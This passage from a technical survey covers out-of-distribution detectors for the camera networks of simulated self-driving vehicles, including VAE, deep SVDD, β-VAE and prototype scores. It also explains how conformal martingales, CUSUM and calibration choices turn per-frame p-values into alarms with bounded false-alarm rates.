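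Deep SVDD takes less computation than the VAE and also worked better. In the 2022 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos compared the scores of frames below and above the rain limit and found less overlap with deep SVDD than with the VAE. Some overlap was inevitable with either method because the rain in their simulations crossed the limit gradually. The road sign also disturbed the SVDD monitor less. The 2020 paper attributes this to the use of several successive frames, and the 2022 paper to the absence of a reconstruction. The two monitors differ in both respects, so it is unclear from that run which explanation is right.

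Deep SVDD trains its network only on normal images, so training does not push foreign images away from the centre c. A foreign image may therefore land close to c by chance and pass as normal. The score is also hard to interpret because it is only a distance. With a VAE, an engineer can compare the frame with its reconstruction and see which part was poorly reconstructed.

### Adversarial autoencoders

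An adversarial autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds an image, but it constrains the codes by training two networks against each other instead of applying a KL penalty. In *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues train one in three repeating phases. The first phase trains the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. The second trains a separate network, the discriminator, to distinguish the encoder's codes from codes drawn from a chosen reference distribution, while training the encoder to make them indistinguishable. The third trains the encoder to predict the classes of labelled images.

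The decoder receives the predicted class along with the code. If the encoder misclassifies a handwritten 7 as a 1, the decoder should produce an image closer to a 1 and so increase the reconstruction error. The score thus depends on both the image and the predicted class.

The experiments used digits, small photographs and gearbox vibrations, not images from vehicle cameras. After training on plain black-and-white digits, the score separated those digits from digits on coloured backgrounds and from photographed house numbers with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.998, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Unfamiliar classes were harder to detect. When training included six of the ten classes and the test included all ten, the area fell to about 0.94 for handwritten digits, 0.84 for house numbers and 0.69 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

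The CIFAR-10 result is the most worrying for a road vehicle, since a camera monitor must deal with photographs of unfamiliar objects. An autoencoder that can reconstruct many kinds of known object may reconstruct an unknown one well enough to give it a normal score. Cai and colleagues concede that other methods achieve larger areas under the curve, and note that theirs uses a shallow network for speed. Ten reconstructions took 21 to 24 ms, but these were of digit images, which are far smaller than camera frames.

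### Does the component's own output help?

The distance network in the braking system outputs a number rather than a class. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, monitored this kind of component with a VAE for regression, a network that estimates the distance and reconstructs the image at the same time. An ordinary VAE pulls the codes for all images towards one reference distribution. This version pulls the code for each image towards the distribution expected at the estimated distance, c:

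L = −KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c)) + E[log p(x|z)] − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))]

During training, the first term keeps the estimated distance close to the true one, the second rewards accurate reconstruction, and the third links the code to the distance. The same network can therefore handle both perception and monitoring for the braking system. On test images, its distance estimates were off by an average of 0.06 m.

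The calculation includes the output because a shift may lie in the distances, or in how they relate to the images, rather than in the images. The paper tests three kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not, as when it rains. For a target shift, the researchers left all distances between 15 and 45 m out of the training data, then tested on the full range. For a label concept shift, they doubled the size of the car ahead. A car that fills more of the picture looks closer, so the network at first estimated much too short a distance.

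The monitor detected examples of all three, but the paper concludes that including the output did not significantly improve on methods that use only the input. The experiments could hardly have shown an improvement, because every shift also changed the images. A car 30 m away looks unfamiliar to a network trained on no cars between 15 and 45 m away, and so does a car twice the usual size. The monitor also reconstructs each frame from q(z|x) at run time, so the estimated distance affects the reconstruction only through training.

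The network computes its distance estimate from the image, so the estimate cannot add information that the image lacks. Suppose a new lens makes distant cars look near, and the frames resemble ordinary frames of nearby cars. The network will then output wrong distances, but neither the frames nor the distances will seem strange. The monitor would need another source, such as radar, to detect the fault. The estimate can still help direct the score towards the parts of the image that matter.

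The method takes 21 ms for N = 10 and 43 ms for N = 20, with no separate distance network to run.

### Weighting pixels by their influence

A saliency map gives each pixel a weight for how much it contributes to the monitored network's output. In their 2022 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos used such maps to reduce false alarms from details that the distance network ignores. They multiplied the squared error at each pixel by its weight s and averaged the result over the height H, width W and number of colours C of the image:

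α = (1/HWC) Σ s(h,w) · (x(h,w,c) − x̂(h,w,c))²

Suppose a road sign accounts for 40 units of squared error and the car ahead for 5. Without weights, the sign makes up nearly nine-tenths of the total. If the sign's pixels are given a hundredth of the weight of the car's, the sign contributes only 0.4 units, and most of the score comes from the car.

The researchers computed the saliency maps in two ways. I-GOS searches for the mask over the image that changes the network's output most, and takes about 4.4 ms. VisualBackProp starts from the network's deepest convolutional layers, which hold less irrelevant detail, and works back to the full resolution of the image in about 1.4 ms. For a deep SVDD monitor, the researchers multiplied each image by its map and trained a new SVDD network on the masked images. With VisualBackProp, that monitor took only 3.5 ms per frame.

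Weighting reduced the effect of the speed-limit sign on the VAE. It also lowered the scores of frames just past the rain limit, which delayed the alarm slightly. Cai and Koutsoukos regard the delay as appropriate because the distance estimate is still accurate at that point. Weighting slightly changes the monitor's purpose, from detecting unfamiliar images to detecting unfamiliarity in the parts of an image that the network uses.

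Weighting the pixels gave mixed results in other experiments. Cai and colleagues weighted their VAE for regression by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. With ten reconstructions, this reduced missed target shifts from 11 in 50 runs to 2, but increased false alarms from none to 3 in 50 normal runs. In one normal run the p-values fell towards the end because the car ahead filled more of the frame and more pixels carried a high weight. The weighting added about 5.5 ms per frame. With N = 20, the median was 48 ms and the slowest frame took 55 ms, so even this monitor could miss the 50 ms deadline that Cai and colleagues say it meets. In the adversarial autoencoder, weighting by saliency made almost no difference.

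A more serious objection is that the saliency map comes from the network being monitored. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car whose distance network had trained only with other cars ahead. The network badly misjudged the distance to a bicycle, and the car hit it. If a network fails because it ignores the bicycle, its saliency map will give the bicycle little weight, and the monitor will discount the pixels that should raise the alarm. Weighting is safest when the network uses the right part of the image but misreads it, as may happen in heavy rain.

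### Naming the feature that changed

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason. For instance, a car with radar could switch to it in heavy rain, but only if the alarm identified rain as the cause. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) look for the cause in the VAE's latent code instead of its reconstructions.

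A β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the VAE's objective by a number β. Values above 1 limit the information in the code, which encourages different numbers in the code to represent different features, such as rain and brightness. If β is too large, the code carries almost no information. A guided search found a good β and code length in about 14 hours, compared with more than a week for trying every combination. The best network had β = 1.4 and a code of 30 numbers, called latent variables.

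The designers then identify which variables respond to which feature. They divide the training scenes into groups in which mainly one feature varies, such as scenes with different amounts of rain. For each variable, they average the change in KL divergence between successive frames over each scene, then measure how much this average differs between scenes. The variables whose averages differ most are the informative ones. This method selected five of the 30 variables. Variable 2 responded most to rain and variable 25 to brightness.

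At run time, the score is the average KL divergence of the five chosen variables from a standard bell curve. For a variable with average μ and spread σ, the divergence is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

For a latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it rises to 4.5 if μ moves to 3 while σ stays at 1. Separate scores for latent variables 2 and 25 show whether rain or brightness caused an alarm. When the rain in a simulated drive rose beyond the training range, the overall score and the rain score both triggered alarms, while the brightness score stayed below its threshold. On a new road with ordinary rain and brightness, only the overall score triggered an alarm, so something other than rain or brightness had to be the cause.

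The separation between features was weak, however. The search maximised the mutual information gap, which would be 1 if each feature had its own variable that captured it completely. The best network reached 0.0018. Variable 25, the brightness variable, was also the second most responsive to rain. The monitor can identify only features that the designers labelled and varied in the training data, and real data rarely have both the labels and the variation. Ramakrishna and colleagues tried the method on part of nuImages, a set of photographs from real drives. Its labels cover objects such as cars and pedestrians, and few of its scenes show one feature changing gradually while the rest stay the same. The traffic score was wrong on two ordinary images, perhaps because a vehicle blended into its background.

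The researchers ran their monitors on a single processor core to imitate a small vehicle computer. The five-variable score took 74 ms, just under the simulated car's period of 77 ms. Using all 30 variables took about 400 ms. The encoder does the same work in both cases, so each of the other 25 variables adds roughly 13 ms. The formula above needs only a few arithmetic operations, so the delay is probably due to inefficient software rather than the method itself. On the same core, deep SVDD took 41 ms and VAE reconstruction 53 ms. The β-VAE monitor used the least memory, 2.5 GB compared with 3.2 and 3.6 GB, because it needs no decoder at run time. One β-VAE can also cover several features, while the paper's alternative uses a separate SVDD network or VAE for each.

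### Fewer images to search

Yang and colleagues return to the nearest-neighbour score but give the monitor fewer images to search. They keep a few prototypes, which they call memories, and score a new frame by its distance to the closest one.

To choose the prototypes, their program picks a training image at random, keeps it, and sets aside every image within a distance d of it. It repeats this with the remaining images until none are left. It then tries swapping prototypes for other images and keeps the swaps that bring the training images closer to their nearest prototype. With d = 0.2, about 2,000 simulated driving images produced 141 prototypes. The whole process took about ten minutes, compared with three hours to train a VAE on the same data.

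The distance is based on structural similarity, a measure designed to match how alike two pictures look to a person. For two small patches in the same position, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + a)/(m₁² + m₂² + a) × (2s₁₂ + b)/(s₁² + s₂² + b)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightnesses of the patches, s₁² and s₂² their variances, s₁₂ their covariance, and a and b small constants that keep the fractions stable. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical patches score 1. The program combines the values for all patches and converts the result into a metric, so the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

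That property lets the monitor skip some comparisons. Suppose a new frame is 0.1 from prototype A, and prototype B is known to be 0.6 from A. Then the frame must be at least 0.5 from B, so the monitor can rule out B as the closest without computing its distance from the frame.

Scoring a frame took 19 ms on average. On the same graphics processor, Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE monitor took 56 ms, and a β-VAE monitor by Sundar and colleagues took 107 ms. Much of the speedup over the original search comes from the smaller set of images. Searching 141 images instead of 8,160 would cut the time from 2.1 seconds to about 36 ms, even with the old distance measure.

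The prototypes also help explain an alarm. The monitor can highlight the pixels that differ most from the nearest prototype, and in the simulated collision these pixels outlined the cyclist. The method needs no neural network and also works on laser scans. Yang and colleagues repeated each one-dimensional scan to form an image. With 24 prototypes, processing each scan took 2 ms.

The prototype method is less suited to varied scenes. In the simulation, the car keeps approaching a stopped vehicle under similar conditions, so a few prototypes can represent many frames. City driving would need many more, which would increase memory use and search time. A larger d reduces the number of prototypes but leaves larger gaps between them, where foreign images can pass as normal. Structural similarity also compares patches in the same position, so a familiar scene viewed from a slightly different angle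 may get a high strangeness score.

The monitor can also search faster by comparing short summaries of the images instead of their pixels. A large vision model, trained in advance on general photographs, can reduce a frame from 150,528 numbers to about a thousand. Searching all 8,160 images would then take about one 150th of the arithmetic. The monitor would spend most of its time running the vision model, and it could miss any difference that the summaries leave out.

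### Transforming the image as a test

iDECODe, a method by Kaur and colleagues, measures strangeness by changing the image and checking how the network's output responds. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the score is the error in a model's equivariance, which the model has learned from the training data for a set of transformations such as rotation. A model is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a matching way. For example, if a network outputs the direction of a road and someone turns the picture by 90 degrees, the output should turn by 90 degrees too. The network learns this behaviour only from normal images, so it's more likely to break down on foreign ones.

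The score needs no decoder and doesn't depend on whether the network can reproduce a traffic sign, but it does depend on the transformations used. For example, a snow-covered street has as clear a top and bottom as a dry one, so a network might handle its rotation correctly and give it a normal score. Each extra transformation also requires another pass through the network. iDECODe scores images one at a time, and a later method, CODiT, applies the same idea to short sequences of frames.

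### Costs compared

The times in the table come from different computers and image sizes, so small differences between rows mean little. Even the ranking of two methods can depend on the setup. Deep SVDD was 17 times as fast as the ten-draw VAE on Cai and Koutsoukos's desktop but only about a quarter faster than VAE reconstruction on Ramakrishna and colleagues' single processor core. The storage column leaves out the calibration scores, which every monitor needs.

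| Score | What it compares | What the monitor stores | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | The frame with every training image | All 8,160 images | 2,098 ms |
| VAE reconstruction | The frame with N reconstructions of it | Encoder and decoder | 37 ms (N = 10), 75 ms (N = 20) |
| Deep SVDD | The network's output with a fixed centre | One network and the centre | 2 ms |
| Adversarial autoencoder | The image with reconstructions based on its predicted class | Encoder and decoder | 21–24 ms (N = 10, digit images) |
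| VAE for regression | The frame with reconstructions from codes tied to distance in training | Encoder, decoder and distance estimator | 21 ms (N = 10), 43 ms (N = 20) |
| Saliency weighting, added to another score | The parts of the frame that influence the monitored network | Needs access to the monitored network | 1–6 ms extra |
| β-VAE | Selected latent variables with a standard bell curve | Encoder only | 74 ms (one processor core) |
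| Prototypes | The frame with the closest stored prototype | 141 images | 19 ms |
| Equivariance | The outputs for an image before and after a transformation | One network | Grows with the number of transformations |

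## How are results from successive frames combined into one alarm?

At 20 frames a second, a valid single-frame test with ε = 0.01 raises about 720 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. Setting ε to 1/72,000 would cut the rate to one an hour, but that would require at least 71,999 calibration images, and the braking system has 2,040.

Combining frames works better than judging each one alone because conditions unlike the training data usually last. Heavy rain makes many frames in a row look strange, whereas a high score on an ordinary frame should soon be followed by normal scores. Cai and Koutsoukos combine the p-values from successive frames with a martingale test, which produces one number that grows when many of the p-values are small.

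### The martingale test as a bet

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, explain the test as gambling. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, on each new p-value, that the inputs are not normal. If the inputs are normal and the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the game is fair, so the capital stays the same on average. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), a bet is fair if its payout, as a function of the p-value, averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.

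The power martingale multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1) for each p-value p. Here ε is a betting parameter between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the alarm threshold of the same name. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. After N p-values, the capital is

M^ε = εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εp_N^(ε−1)

A small ε pays well only for very small p-values, and an ε close to 1 hardly bets at all. Nobody knows the best value in advance, so the mixture martingale spreads the starting capital evenly over all of them:

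M = ∫₀¹ M^ε dε

Ten p-values of 0.01 raise the gambler's capital from 1 to about 1.8 × 10⁸, whose natural logarithm is about 19. The best single ε for these p-values, 0.22, would have yielded only six times as much. Ten p-values of 0.5 reduce the capital from 1 to about 0.2.

As long as the bets are fair, the probability that the capital ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The single-frame test is almost certain to raise a false alarm within the first minute.

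A single p-value of exactly 0 makes the product infinite whatever the other nine p-values are, because zero raised to a negative power is infinite. Without the "+1" correction, the formula that Cai and Koutsoukos use gives 0 for about one exchangeable frame in 2,041. Their 108 normal braking runs contain about 15,000 frames, so about seven frames should have a p-value of 0. They report at most two false alarms in any setting, so their software presumably replaced the zeros with a small number, although the published algorithms include no such step. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,041, and log M for ten p-values can't exceed about 44.

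### Ten reconstructions or ten frames

Cai and Koutsoukos's two detectors get their N p-values from different places. The VAE detector draws N reconstructions of the current frame and computes M from that frame alone. It then carries evidence from one frame to the next with CUSUM, a running sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ)

The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. The allowance δ keeps it from growing during normal driving. When the sum passes a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and typically resets the sum to zero. The published formula adds M itself, but M becomes so large that the experiments use its logarithm instead.

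In one setting that Cai and Koutsoukos tested, N is 10, the allowance is 6 and the threshold is 156. If every reconstruction of every frame has a p-value of 0.01, log M stays at 19, so the sum rises by 13 per frame and passes 156 after about 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds. A frame with ten p-values of 0.5 lowers the sum by 7.6. If a road sign produces five frames with p-values of 0.01, the sum climbs to 65, and nine frames with p-values of 0.5 bring it back to zero.

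A detector that used log M without the running sum would have raised many false alarms, because the log M values for normal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%.

The SVDD detector computes M from the latest N frames, because Deep SVDD gives the same score each time it processes a frame and repeated runs on one frame would add nothing. The frames form a sliding window in which each new p-value replaces the oldest. The detector raises an alarm as soon as log M exceeds its threshold. With a window of ten frames and a threshold of 14, if the p-values drop suddenly from 0.5 to 0.01, the ninth frame with the low p-value triggers the alarm, after 0.45 seconds.

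The two designs respond differently to a weak but lasting change. If every p-value is 0.05, log M stays at about 7.7. The CUSUM sum then rises by 1.7 per frame and passes its threshold of 156 after 94 frames, or nearly five seconds. The sliding window never raises an alarm, because log M stays below its threshold of 14.

### Fisher's method in another form

The formula for M simplifies because it depends only on the product of the p-values. Let L be the sum of their logarithms with the sign reversed, L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N). Then

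M = ∫₀¹ ε^N e^((1−ε)L) dε

For a fixed N, M increases whenever L increases, so a threshold on M is just a threshold on L. Fisher's method, a much older way of combining p-values, uses the same sum. If the N p-values are independent and evenly spread, 2L follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is

p = e^(−L) × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(N−1)/(N−1)!)

The table applies both calculations to ten p-values.

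| Ten p-values | M | log M | Fisher's combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.84 |
| Nine of 0.5 and one of 1/2,041 | 0.85 | −0.2 | 0.12 |
| All 0.1 | 38 | 3.6 | 0.0008 |
| All 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 19.0 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The second row shows why combining frames reduces false alarms. One frame stranger than every example in the calibration set would trigger a single-frame test, but it barely changes the combined result for the window.

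Fisher's formula also converts the SVDD detector's threshold into a false-alarm rate. With ten frames, a log M of 14 corresponds to a combined p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. If the p-values were independent and evenly spread, the detector would flag about one normal window in 140 million, or one every 2,000 hours of driving.

### CODiT and strange sequences of ordinary frames

Both detectors can miss a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same image. If the frozen image is an ordinary view of the road, its p-value is unremarkable however often it repeats. M also does not depend on the order of the frames in the window. A skid is similarly hard to detect because it shows in how the view changes, not in any single frame.

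*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) scores a whole window of frames at once. Its program takes 16 successive frames from a normal drive and randomly doubles their speed, shuffles them, reverses them, reverses only the second half, or leaves them unchanged. A neural network learns to identify which of these five transformations was applied, and its error on this task is the nonconformity score. In normal driving, the network can identify the transformation from the movement of the road. With a frozen camera, all five transformations produce the same 16 identical frames, so the network can do no better than chance.

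A foreign window may look normal under one of the changes, so CODiT repeats the task with n randomly chosen changes, computes a p-value for each, and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. It raises an alarm if the combined p-value is below ε. On recordings of skidding cars, choosing from all five kinds of change instead of three raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.85–0.88 to 0.91. Each p-value takes about 3 ms to compute, so computing the 20 used in the driving experiments one after another would take about 60 ms, slightly more than the braking system allows per frame.

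Overlapping windows from one drive are not independent, so Kaur and colleagues take only one random window from each calibration drive. They repeat the draw to get a separate calibration list for each of the n p-values. This lets them prove that the probability of a false alarm on a window is at most ε.

The proof has a gap because it treats the n p-values as independent. The program chooses the changes independently but applies them all to the same window. If that window is dark or blurred, every change is harder to identify, and the p-values tend to be small together.

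In tests on normal drives, false alarms stayed well below ε when the calibration set had only 14 windows. So few windows make the p-values coarse, which makes Fisher's method conservative and can hide the effect of dependence. With about 862 overlapping windows, the average false-alarm rate was close to ε. These tests used values of ε from 0.05 to 0.5, so they do not show whether the false-alarm rate would stay close to ε at the far smaller values a car needs. At 0.05, a monitor that checked a new window with every frame would flag 3,600 normal windows an hour.

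### Are the p-values independent?

Cai and Koutsoukos claimed in 2020 that the VAE detector's p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, based on a theorem about exchangeable sequences. In Vovk and colleagues' version of the theorem, each new input is added to the comparison set, as in the ship detector, whereas a vehicle monitor keeps the comparison set fixed.

For the theorem to apply, the reconstructions would also have to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, not just with one another. When Cai and Koutsoukos withdrew the claim in 2022, they also stopped promising a "well-calibrated false alarm rate" in the abstract and instead reported a very small number of false alarms in the experiments.

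Suppose, as an extreme case, that the ten reconstructions of a frame are so alike that they all have the same p-value. Then log M reaches 19 whenever that p-value is 0.01 or less, which happens for one normal frame in a hundred. If the ten p-values were independent, log M would reach 19 for only about three normal frames in 100 billion. Real reconstructions fall somewhere between these cases, and neither paper measures where.

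The SVDD detector uses different frames, but successive frames from a moving car are much alike. They must be exchangeable with the calibration images, which come from many runs in shuffled order. The 2020 paper argues that frames in a short window are approximately exchangeable with each other if the camera's frame rate is high relative to the car's motion, because they then differ mainly by random noise. But ten nearly identical frames would also be exchangeable with each other, and their p-values would be nearly identical too.

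The braking results suggest that dependence between p-values has a large effect. With a window of ten frames and a threshold of 12, independent p-values would produce about 0.001 false alarms in 15,000 frames, but Cai and Koutsoukos counted one. With a window of 15 frames and a threshold of 13, they counted two, whereas independent p-values would again produce far less than one. The counts are small, and p-values of zero may have contributed, but chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

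Uniform p-values would not be enough even if a monitor had them, because they can still depend on one another. *WATCH* (2025), which develops martingales for monitoring AI systems in use, gives an example with three observations whose p-values are each exactly uniform but not independent. The later observations depend on the order of the earlier ones, and the earlier p-values reveal that order. A gambler could therefore use the earlier p-values to bet on later ones and win on average, even though nothing had changed.

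### One calibration list for the whole drive

Comparing every frame with the same calibration set makes the p-values dependent, even if the frames themselves are independent. If the calibration images happen to have unusually low strangeness scores, every frame of the drive gets a p-value that is too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this dependence is positive, and that the p-values would be independent if each were computed against all earlier data instead.

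Bates and colleagues calculate that the correlation between any two p-values is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration scores. With 2,040 scores, the correlation is about 0.0005, which is negligible for a window of ten frames. But its effect grows with the number of frames. When Fisher's method combines three times as many p-values as there are calibration scores, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of about 20%. In an hour, the braking system's camera would deliver 35 times as many frames as there are calibration scores, and the same calculation gives a true rate of 39%.

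These rates are averages over possible calibration sets. With three times as many p-values, one calibration set in ten would give a false-alarm rate of about 72% or more. Bates and colleagues correct Fisher's test for the shared calibration set, but their version still assumes that the new inputs are independent.

The vehicle detectors' short memory limits this problem. The SVDD detector combines at most ten or twenty frames, and CUSUM's allowance keeps small biases from accumulating. The similarity between neighbouring frames affects these detectors much more than the shared list does.

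### What autocorrelation analysis can justify

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the frames in a window are dependent, and choose the window's size by autocorrelation analysis, which measures how strongly the scores of frames a given distance apart rise and fall together. In the braking system, the average autocorrelation drops below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, so they conclude that a window should have more than nine frames and use ten. The correlation fades after seven frames for the car that steers from camera images and after six for recordings of real drives, and the example windows again have ten frames.

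The measurement shows that frames ten apart are nearly uncorrelated, but the frames inside a ten-frame window are only one to nine apart, where the correlation is higher. To get ten nearly uncorrelated p-values, the detector would have to use every tenth frame instead of ten consecutive ones. Those ten frames would span 4.5 seconds, in which a car at 97 km/h travels 121 m, farther than the roughly 100 m to the stopped car.

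A longer window includes more varied frames, so the analysis has some practical value. It can't restore the guarantee, and Cai and Koutsoukos don't claim that it does. They argue that foreign inputs still produce many small p-values, which the martingale detects. They chose the thresholds by trial on the simulated runs, aiming for a short delay and fewer than two false alarms.

The single-frame guarantee holds to the extent that a frame is exchangeable with the calibration images, but the combined alarm has no proven false-alarm rate. M is a reasonable measure of how strange the recent frames are, though a value of 100 no longer means that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The only way to estimate how often the alarm sounds in normal driving is to count alarms in test runs.

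Some rules for combining p-values are valid however the p-values depend on each other. Twice the average of a set of p-values is a valid p-value, and so is the smallest p-value multiplied by the number of p-values (the Bonferroni method). *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT with such rules. It computes Fisher's combined p-value for each sliding window of a drive, then merges the windows' values to bound the false-alarm rate for the whole drive.

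This protection reduces sensitivity to persistent anomalies. Ten p-values of 0.01 merge to 0.02 under the averaging rule and to 0.1 under Bonferroni, so persistence adds no evidence. Both rules must remain valid even if the tenth strange window only repeats the first. The bound also requires each window's p-value to be valid, so the gap in CODiT's proof affects it too.

### Martingales for long drives

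Suppose for now that the p-values are independent. Even then, a martingale that runs from the start of a long drive can be slow to detect a change, because the gambler keeps losing capital while conditions are normal. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm of the capital falls by 0.19 per frame on average, or about 13,900 over an hour. If heavy rain then makes every p-value 0.01, each frame adds 1.6 to the logarithm, and the gambler needs more than seven minutes to recover the losses.

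Vovk and colleagues avoid this with a conformal form of CUSUM, which divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches c. The average time to a false alarm is then at least c frames, so c can be set without searching for a threshold. At 20 frames per second, a c of 72,000 gives an average of at least an hour. Seven frames with p-values of 0.01 would multiply the capital by 5⁷, or 78,125, and trigger the alarm after 0.35 seconds. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the ratios of the current capital to every earlier value and raises an alarm when the sum reaches c. It never raises an alarm later than CUSUM and has the same guarantee.

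On a real road, a sign that looks strange for seven frames in a row would also set off this alarm. The thresholds in the vehicle experiments are much higher partly to allow for such runs.

Vovk and colleagues tested their methods by training a model on data on white wines and then switching the stream to red ones. In one test the capital reached about 10⁷⁰. With some other scores, it stopped growing partway through because red wines had been added to the comparison set and had come to count as normal. Although reusing a fixed calibration set has a drawback, it lets a vehicle monitor avoid this problem.

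In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the detection delay of a plain conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the delay can grow with the square root of c. Mixing several bets does not prevent this, because during a long normal stretch most of the remaining capital ends up with the bets that lose least, and these may be poor at detecting the change that eventually comes.

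To fix this, they start a new mixture at every frame and add up the capital of all the mixtures. The newest ones have no losses to recover, and their capital is still spread evenly over the bets. The delay then grows only as the logarithm of c divided by the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. They prove that no method can do better in the long run in the setting they study. In one simulation with a late change, a restarted test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm was about 350 times as fast as the plain martingale.

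The SVDD detector's sliding window is one of these restarted mixtures, always begun N frames ago. Using every starting point would cost little more. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulate five power bets, and for each one a monitor needs to keep only a running total R, which it updates with every new p-value:

R ← (R + 1) × εp^(ε−1)

The average of the five totals is the number to compare with c. The method controls both the average time to a false alarm and the chance of an early one. The probability of a false alarm in the first m frames is at most m/c. For a one-minute drive of 1,200 frames and c = 72,000, this limit is 1.7%.

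Other recent work improves the bets or relaxes the definition of normal. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) learns the payout function from the p-values as they arrive, instead of fixing it in advance. WATCH weights the calibration examples so that the test can adapt to some kinds of shift. Software by Hennhöfer and colleagues includes both standard and restarted martingales, so an engineer doesn't have to write them from scratch but must still decide how to respond to an alarm.

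These methods do not solve the problem of a moving camera. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas assume independent observations before and after the change, and a faster test built on that assumption also reacts faster when a road sign comes into view. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes the threshold from the highest values that the martingale reaches in complete normal runs. Its proof requires whole runs to be exchangeable with one another but allows the frames within a run to be closely related, as they are on a road.

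## What should the monitor be calibrated on, and how is its threshold set?

Two vehicles can run the same network with the same ε but have quite different false-alarm rates, because each compares new inputs with its own stored sample of normal data. The engineer chooses how many examples the sample contains, which recordings they come from, and whether each score describes a frame or a whole drive.

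### How far one calibration set can be from the average

The limit of ε holds on average over possible calibration sets, but each vehicle uses only one. If the calibration scores are independent and no two are equal, a short calculation gives the spread around that average.

Let m be ε(n + 1), rounded down, where n is the number of calibration scores. The corrected test raises an alarm when fewer than m calibration scores are at least as large as the new score. The alarm threshold is therefore the m-th highest calibration score, and the true false-alarm rate is the share of all normal inputs that score above it.

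Now replace each stored score with the share of normal inputs that score above it. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, and the m-th highest score has the m-th smallest share. The m-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution, so

true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(m, n + 1 − m)

Its mean is m/(n + 1) and its variance is m(n + 1 − m)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

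Cai and Koutsoukos's steering experiment had 127 calibration images. At ε = 0.05, ε(n + 1) is 6.4, so m is 6. Across calibration sets of this size, the true false-alarm rate has a mean of 6/128, or 4.7%, and a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The rate would be above 8% for about one set in 18. With the 2,040 images of the braking experiment, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

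| Calibration scores (n) | Smallest p-value, 1/(n + 1) | ε | m | Mean false-alarm rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 1 | 5.0% | 4.8 points |
| 127 | 0.8% | 5% | 6 | 4.7% | 1.9 points |
| 2,040 | 0.05% | 5% | 102 | 5.0% | 0.5 points |
| 127 | 0.8% | 1% | 1 | 0.8% | 0.8 points |
| 2,040 | 0.05% | 1% | 20 | 1.0% | 0.2 points |

The standard deviation is roughly the rate divided by the square root of m, the number of calibration scores above the threshold. To get a standard deviation of a tenth of the rate, an engineer needs m to be about 100, which takes about 2,000 calibration scores in total for a rate of 5% and 10,000 for a rate of 1%. A calibration set just large enough to produce the smallest p-value needed has m = 1, so the standard deviation is about as large as the rate.

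### A bound for the set the vehicle carries

An engineer who wants to limit the false-alarm rate for one particular calibration set can raise the threshold. The number of calibration scores that fall in the top 5% of the normal score distribution follows a binomial distribution. If fewer than m scores fall there, setting the threshold at the m-th highest score gives a false-alarm rate above 5%. With 127 scores, the chance of exceeding 5% is 4.4% for m = 3 and 11.6% for m = 4. An engineer who accepts a 10% chance must therefore use the third-highest score as the threshold instead of the sixth-highest.

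The average false-alarm rate then falls to 2.3%, less than half the rate the engineer was willing to accept. With 2,040 scores, the same precaution raises the threshold only from the 102nd-highest score to about the 89th-highest, and the average rate falls only to 4.4%.

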